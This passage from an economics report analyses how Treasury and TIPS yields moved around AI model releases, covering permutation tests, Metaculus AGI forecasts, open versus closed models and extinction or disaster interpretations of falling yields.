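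Growth can similarly outweigh a later disaster that people survive. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that runs the whole economy and then stops working, so people must rebuild with technology they do not understand. If consumption has risen twentyfold and then falls by 90%, people are still twice as rich as before the boom. A bond payment is then worth a quarter of its normal value to them, so the prospect of boom and collapse together raises the yield. The collapse would make bonds more valuable only if it destroyed more than 95% of consumption, and few governments would still pay their debts after that.

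A survivable disaster that comes before extinction has a much more visible effect. Suppose savers see a 2% chance that an AI-enabled attack halves consumption in year 3 and AI then kills everyone in year 8. If γ = 2 and bonds pay in full, the five-year yield falls by 1.2 points because the bond would pay survivors when they badly need the money. The ten-year yield rises by 0.2 points because that bond would mature after everyone is dead. The forward rate for years 6 to 10 therefore rises by about 1.6 points (own arithmetic).

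The attack might also prevent the extinction by prompting protective rules. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected early disasters to do this before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. If savers thought the attack had a 50% chance of preventing extinction, and that consumption would still be half its normal level in year 10, the ten-year yield would fall by 0.2 points instead of rising by 0.2.

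## What Treasury yields around AI model releases reveal

Changes in yields on dates when investors learn something about AI are a better guide to what bond investors believe about AI than surveys of AI experts or the level of yields, provided that other important news doesn't tend to arrive on the same dates. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields fell around the release of new AI models. If investors had taken the releases as signs of extinction or of a boom that would make everyone richer, yields should have risen.

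### Thirty release dates

The first version of the study covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, according to the abstract by Andrews and Farboodi. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. They are the dates of major updates to the main models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, the four companies that ranked most consistently near the top of Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025.

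Some people know about a model before its release. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week early. Andrews and Farboodi therefore measure the change in Treasury yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, and from 30 before to 30 after. In a simple average of the longer windows, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after release.

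The windows overlap a great deal, since thirty windows of 60 trading days add up to 1,800 days and the whole period has only about 800 (own arithmetic). For their main results, Andrews and Farboodi use a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of every release whose window includes that day. If a day comes five days after one release and ten days before another, the regression divides that day's change between them. This division is fully correct only if every release affects yields by the same amount and on the same schedule.

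In the regression, yields begin to fall 10 to 15 days before the release. Leaks could explain this, but so could unrelated news. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, report that across 17 releases the ten-year yield fell by 0.066 points in a three-day window and by 0.09 points over fifteen days. If most of the fall happens within the three-day window, unrelated news is a less likely cause.

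### Ruling out chance

Long-term yields often move by a tenth of a percentage point for no obvious reason, so the average fall around model releases means little without a benchmark. Andrews and Farboodi built one by repeating their whole calculation 5,000 times, each time using 30 random trading days, with the same number in each calendar year as the actual release dates. The p-value is the share of those repetitions in which the random dates produced a change at least as extreme as the real one.

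This permutation test assumes that release dates are random within each year, which may not be true because a company might rush out its own model after a rival's release. A second test, the time-shift test, keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the series of yields up to 199 trading days earlier or later. It makes no assumption about how companies time their releases, but it assumes that changes in yields follow the same statistical pattern throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after each release, so it excludes the eight most recent dates, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

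With 15-day windows, the fall in the ten-year Treasury yield has a p-value below 0.01 in the permutation test and of 0.04 in the time-shift test. With 30-day windows, the p-values are 0.04 and 0.19. For ten-year TIPS, they are 0.01 and 0.07 with 15-day windows, and 0.08 and 0.21 with 30-day windows.

Testing many bonds at once makes it more likely that one will look unusual by chance. Andrews and Farboodi therefore corrected the p-values in the next table for the number of bonds. The p-values cover Treasuries and TIPS at all maturities together. The table also groups the releases by how forecasters judged them.

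| Releases | Test | 15-day windows | 30-day windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought forecasts of AGI closer | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 that brought forecasts of AGI closer | Time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts of AGI back | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts of AGI back | Time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

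The evidence from all 30 releases is moderate. Doubling the smaller p-value in each row to correct for the choice between two windows gives 0.078 and 0.16 for the full set, and 0.014 and 0.06 for the 17 releases that brought forecasts closer (own arithmetic).

### Good and bad news about AI progress

The forecasts come from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. For one question, they predict when a single AI system will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. Andrews and Farboodi count a release as good news about AI progress if the median predicted date became earlier during the 15-day window around the release, and as bad news if the date became later.

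Yields fell significantly around the good news and not around the bad news, but this does not prove that the two groups differ, because the bad-news estimates are imprecise too. A more direct test is to rank all 30 releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then compare the rankings. For ten-year TIPS and 15-day windows, the correlation between the rankings is 0.61, with a p-value below 0.01. Yields tended to fall more when the predicted date of AGI moved closer by more. With 30-day windows, the correlation drops to 0.22, which could easily be chance. The difference between good and bad news is suggestive, but it would be more convincing if the correlation held in the longer window.

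Yields didn't rise after bad news, although they should have if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the bad news was also good, only less so. On a separate Metaculus question, the probability that AI would reach human-level intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good releases and 0.5 points around the 13 bad ones. Nearly all of these changes come from 2022 and 2023, because forecasters were almost certain after that that AI would reach this level in time.

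This explanation raises another puzzle, because if nearly every release is good news and good news lowers yields, investors could profit by buying bonds before each release. Their buying should lower yields in advance, until releases no longer move yields on average. A long run of surprises in one direction is possible when a technology keeps improving faster than people expect, but it becomes less plausible the longer it lasts.

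The results do not depend on any one release, which matters because OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. When Andrews and Farboodi leave out two or three dates, yields still fall around good-news releases, although the fall is statistically insignificant for some combinations. At longer maturities, the fall also remains significant when they control for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, or when they draw their random dates only from days of Federal Reserve meetings or inflation reports. The estimates for 2023, 2024 and 2025 all have the same sign. The 2025 estimate is especially useful because the abstract of the first version had already reported falling yields for 2023–24.

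Two other findings make it less likely that the falls in yields reflected news about a distant transformation of the economy. Around the good-news releases, TIPS yields fell most at short maturities, where expectations of monetary policy matter more than AI's possible effects in the 2040s. Neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, moved in a clearly unusual way. Nvidia's share price is volatile enough that it could hide a sizeable effect, but it would still be odd for news about AI to move government bonds without visibly moving the shares of the company that profits most directly from AI.

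### A test for extinction beliefs

Yields could have fallen because investors came to think that extinction, or a future of unlimited plenty, was less likely. Andrews and Farboodi check whether this alone can explain their results by comparing the prices of two bonds that pay on the same date.

At the yields of 19 November 2026, an ordinary ten-year Treasury that pays $100 once, at maturity, would cost about $61.10, and a TIPS claim to $100 of today's purchasing power would cost about $75.11. The ratio of the first price to the second is 0.813. If investors lowered their estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years from 5% to 3%, both prices would rise by 2.1% and the ratio would stay the same. If they instead expected inflation to be 0.1 percentage points lower each year, only the ordinary Treasury would gain value, and the ratio would rise to about 0.821 (own arithmetic, treating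 both as zero-coupon yields). A change in the ratio therefore means that something other than the chance of extinction or unlimited plenty has changed.

Around the 30 releases, the ratio hardly moved at short maturities but rose at longer ones. Andrews and Farboodi describe the rise as marginally significant from nine years onwards and increasingly significant at longer maturities. They also say they "strongly reject" the hypothesis that changes in these extreme probabilities explain everything, but "marginally significant" fits the evidence better.

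Even a firm rejection would rule out only the possibility that the probabilities of extreme outcomes were all that changed. Andrews and Farboodi note that the ratio rose because ordinary Treasuries gained value relative to TIPS, which suggests that investors expected lower long-run inflation. But inflation expectations do not explain why TIPS yields also fell. Investors could have become less worried about extinction, which would lower both yields, while also coming to expect less inflation, which would raise the ratio.

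Splitting the releases by type of news weakens the test further. Around the bad-news releases, the gap between ordinary Treasury yields and TIPS yields narrowed at all maturities, though TIPS yields hardly changed. Around the good-news releases, when TIPS yields fell a lot, the gap narrowed significantly only at the longest maturities. Some of the movement in the ratio therefore comes from releases that contributed little to the fall in real yields.

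Corporate bonds offer a similar comparison, since a corporate bond and a Treasury of the same maturity also pay at about the same time. Corporate yields fell along with Treasury yields around good-news releases, and the spread between them did not change significantly. Less fear of extinction would produce this pattern, but so could lower growth expectations if they did not affect the chance of corporate default.

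The ratio cannot identify fear of a partial disaster either. Suppose a disaster with probability p multiplies marginal utility by m, and both bonds then pay the same share R of their normal real value. This risk multiplies both prices by 1 + p(Rm − 1), so the ratio does not change (own derivation). It changes only if investors expect one bond to keep more of its real value in the disaster than the other. Fear of an inflationary war would favour TIPS and lower the ratio, while fear of a deflationary slump would favour ordinary Treasuries and raise it.

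### Level and slope

To measure what investors might have changed their minds about, Andrews and Farboodi use forward rates that start ten years ahead. They assume that AI changes the growth rate permanently from then on, and that investors are unsure how large the change will be. Let n be the number of years after year ten, v the variance of investors' beliefs about the permanent growth rate, and δ the yearly chance of either extinction or unlimited plenty. Leaving out influences unrelated to AI, the average forward rate over those n years is

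forward rate = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²nv

Changes in expected growth or in δ shift the level of this rate by the same amount for every n. Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate more at longer horizons. Someone who is wrong about permanent growth by 1% a year is wrong about consumption by about 10% after ten years and 20% after twenty. The variance of future consumption therefore grows with the square of n. Dividing by n years gives a deduction from the average rate that grows in proportion to n, so greater uncertainty would show up as a downward slope.

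Andrews and Farboodi calculate the average change in these rates for TIPS over 30-day windows around all 30 releases. To remove the general trend in rates, they subtract the average change across all 30-day windows. They then fit a straight line to the result for payments due 11 to 20 years ahead.

The level falls by 0.098 percentage points, a larger drop than in all but about 1.3% of the random draws. The slope is 0.0003 points a year, which is typical of the draws. If investors' uncertainty about the permanent growth rate had risen from a standard deviation of 1% to 1.1%, the slope with γ = 2 would have been about −0.004 (own arithmetic). On this model, uncertainty about long-run growth explains almost none of the fall. Andrews and Farboodi started at ten years because the data looked roughly linear from there, so the starting point is somewhat arbitrary.

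If lower expected growth caused the whole fall, the average release reduced expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, assuming γ = 2. If a lower chance of the extreme outcomes caused it, the average release reduced their yearly chance by 0.098 percentage points. Across 30 releases, these reductions would total 1.47 and 2.93 points, and Andrews and Farboodi find such magnitudes surprisingly large.

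The totals are probably too large. Unlike the main regression, this calculation takes a simple average across overlapping windows, so multiplying by 30 counts many days more than once. The total for extreme outcomes is also hard to reconcile with the initial level of rates. To fall by 2.93 percentage points, the yearly chance must have started at 2.93% or higher, which amounts to at least a 59% chance over thirty years. The thirty-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, so impatience and growth together would have had to contribute less than zero to it, unless fear of partial disasters was already lowering the rate (own arithmetic).

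### The same fall as fear of a partial disaster

Andrews and Farboodi leave partial disasters out of this calculation. Including them allows a third interpretation of the fall in yields. The derivation and estimates that follow are this report's own inference.

Suppose that in every year after year ten there is a probability p of a disaster that permanently destroys a share b of consumption, and that TIPS pay in full. Each year then multiplies the expected stochastic discount factor by

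D = 1 + p((1 − b)^(−γ) − 1)

If disasters in different years are independent, n years multiply it by D^n. The average forward rate over those years changes by −log(D^n)/n, which is −log D for every n. A constant risk of partial disaster therefore shifts the level of forward rates and leaves the slope unchanged, just as extinction risk does. For small risks, the measured change in the level is

change in level = γ × (change in g) + (change in δ) − (change in p) × ((1 − b)^(−γ) − 1)

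We cannot work out from the average fall of 0.098 points alone how much each of the three beliefs changed. The table shows how much each would have to change on its own to produce that fall.

| Belief about the years after year ten | Change needed per release, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Expected growth, γ = 2 | −0.049 |
| Yearly chance of extinction or unlimited plenty | −0.098 |
| Yearly chance of a 30% loss, γ = 2 | +0.094 |
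| Yearly chance of a 50% loss, γ = 2 | +0.033 |
| Yearly chance of a 30% loss, γ = 4 | +0.031 |

Investors who thought each new model made a disaster slightly more likely would therefore have bid yields down by the amount that Andrews and Farboodi found. They could also have become more worried about extinction at the same time. If the average release raised their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction by 0.1 points, their estimate of the chance of a 30% loss would have to rise by 0.19 points instead of 0.094 to produce the same fall in yields.

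The disaster reading is easier to believe than the extinction reading. It would be odd if rapid AI progress had reassured investors about humanity's survival, or had made them think unlimited plenty less likely, but it could plausibly have made them more afraid of disaster.

But it assumes that the extra risk is about the same in every year from year ten to year twenty, since a danger concentrated in a few of those years would change the slope. It also assumes that TIPS pay in full in a disaster. The effect would vanish if they paid only 49%, the recovery threshold for a 30% loss with γ = 2. Finally, it assumes that the losses are permanent. If the economy always recovered within a few years, the chance that a payment arrived during a disaster would be about the same in year eleven as in year twenty, and forward rates between those years would hardly change.

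The other evidence for this reading is weak. Disasters bankrupt companies, so greater fear of them should widen the gap between corporate and Treasury yields. If corporate bonds paid 30% less than Treasuries in the disaster, an increase of 0.094 points in p would widen the gap by about 0.06 points. Instead, the gap narrowed slightly around good-news releases and widened significantly around bad-news releases, when Treasury yields hardly fell. The equity premium would be a better test, but nobody can measure it precisely over a few weeks. The S&P 500's lack of movement is also inconclusive, because fear of disaster can raise or lower share prices.

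The total is a problem for this reading, as it is for the others. Thirty increases of 0.094 points would add 2.8 points to the yearly chance of disaster, more than the 1.7% yearly chance that Barro estimated for the twentieth century. Even after a generous correction for overlapping windows, investors' estimate of the chance of disaster would have had to rise sharply in three years.

### Open and closed models

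Nearly all the releases in the study are closed models, which customers can use only through the company that owns them. Developers of open-weight models publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download, modify and run them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated the analysis with 24 closed and 23 open models released between late 2022 and 2025. The open models came from companies such as Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

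Over 15-day windows, the thirty-year Treasury yield fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases, which agrees with Andrews and Farboodi. It rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open releases. The rise is less certain than the fall, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.08, but the difference between the two groups is highly significant. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the average effect was close to zero.

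The difference between open and closed releases is a problem for any explanation in which investors respond to AI progress in general, because forecasts of AGI moved by similar amounts around both. The two kinds of model also use similar technology, although the open ones tend to be less capable. Björkegren looked at whether other factors could explain the difference, including how well a model performed, how close it was to the best available and whether an open model came from China, but none did so consistently.

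He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought AGI forecasts closer and those that pushed them back, which conflicts with the split Andrews and Farboodi report. The two analyses use different lists of models and cover different periods. Andrews and Farboodi find that their pattern holds, though with less statistical significance, when they add 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek. With samples this small, another year of releases could change either result.

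Inflation accounts for much of the contrast. Thirty-year TIPS yields fell by 0.07 to 0.10 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.07 to 0.09 around open ones, so the real movements were a little over half as large as the nominal ones. The gap between the two groups was still 0.15 to 0.18 percentage points, with p-values from 0.01 to 0.04, but neither movement was clearly significant on its own in every specification.

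These results could fit the theory of disasters if investors believed that open models make extinction more likely, because nobody can withdraw them or repair their safeguards, and that closed models make survivable disasters more likely. The second belief seems implausible, because an attack that uses a stolen or misused model is at least as easy with an open one. Björkegren also finds some sign that the VIX, the index of expected stock market volatility, rose around open releases relative to closed ones. If fear of partial disaster had pushed yields down around closed releases, one would expect the VIX to have risen more around them, though it covers only the next thirty days.

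He suggests three more ordinary explanations. Many companies can build on an open model, and they may need to borrow to do so, which would raise interest rates. Investors may also expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely. Finally, the release dates of the two groups may just have happened to coincide with different economic news.

### Other reasons for yields to fall

Economists have proposed three explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields without any change in the fear of catastrophe. First, the gains may go to people who hold risky assets, leaving those who price safe bonds with less. In Caleb Maresca's model, which Marginal Revolution summarises, this lowers yields slightly at every maturity and widens the equity premium from 6% to over 20%. Chen's model of a boom that bypasses the typical investor is similar. Second, the gains may go to rich people who save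 most of what they receive, creating a savings glut. But in Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2026), the investment boom raises the interest rate at first and lowers it only later, so the theory does not easily explain why short-term yields also fell. Third, faster growth may make public debt safer. Kung and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, because tax revenue rises much more than spending, and would lower nominal Treasury yields by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully priced it in. If investors had become less worried about default, the price of credit default swaps, which insure bondholders against it, should have fallen. Andrews and Farboodi find no strong pattern in five-year swaps on US debt around the releases, although five-year Treasury yields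 fell. This counts against the explanation, but not decisively, because the swaps do not cover losses from inflation and are a poor guide to the risk of default in the 2040s.

These explanations would all lower interest rates, but companies that borrow to build data centres push rates up. The Dallas Fed (2026) reported that Wall Street expected about $300 billion of AI-related investment-grade bonds in 2026. By its estimate, these could add at most an eighth as much long-term interest-rate risk to the market as Treasury borrowing. In Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), analysts attribute the sell-off in May, which took thirty-year yields to their highest level since 2007, to AI investment, inflation and changing expectations of the Federal Reserve.

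The event study ends in December 2025, before most of this happened. Later in 2026, worries about AI companies' revenue sent the Nasdaq 100 down 5.5% in a week, and ten-year Treasury yields fell by about 0.17 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles*. Bad news about AI lowered yields that week, even though good news had lowered them in the study. These results are compatible if the bad news concerned profits and borrowing rather than what the technology can do. But a new model now changes expectations about both finances and capabilities, so repeating the study with releases from 2026 would require separating the effect of investors' beliefs about the future from the effect of the bonds that AI companies are about to sell.
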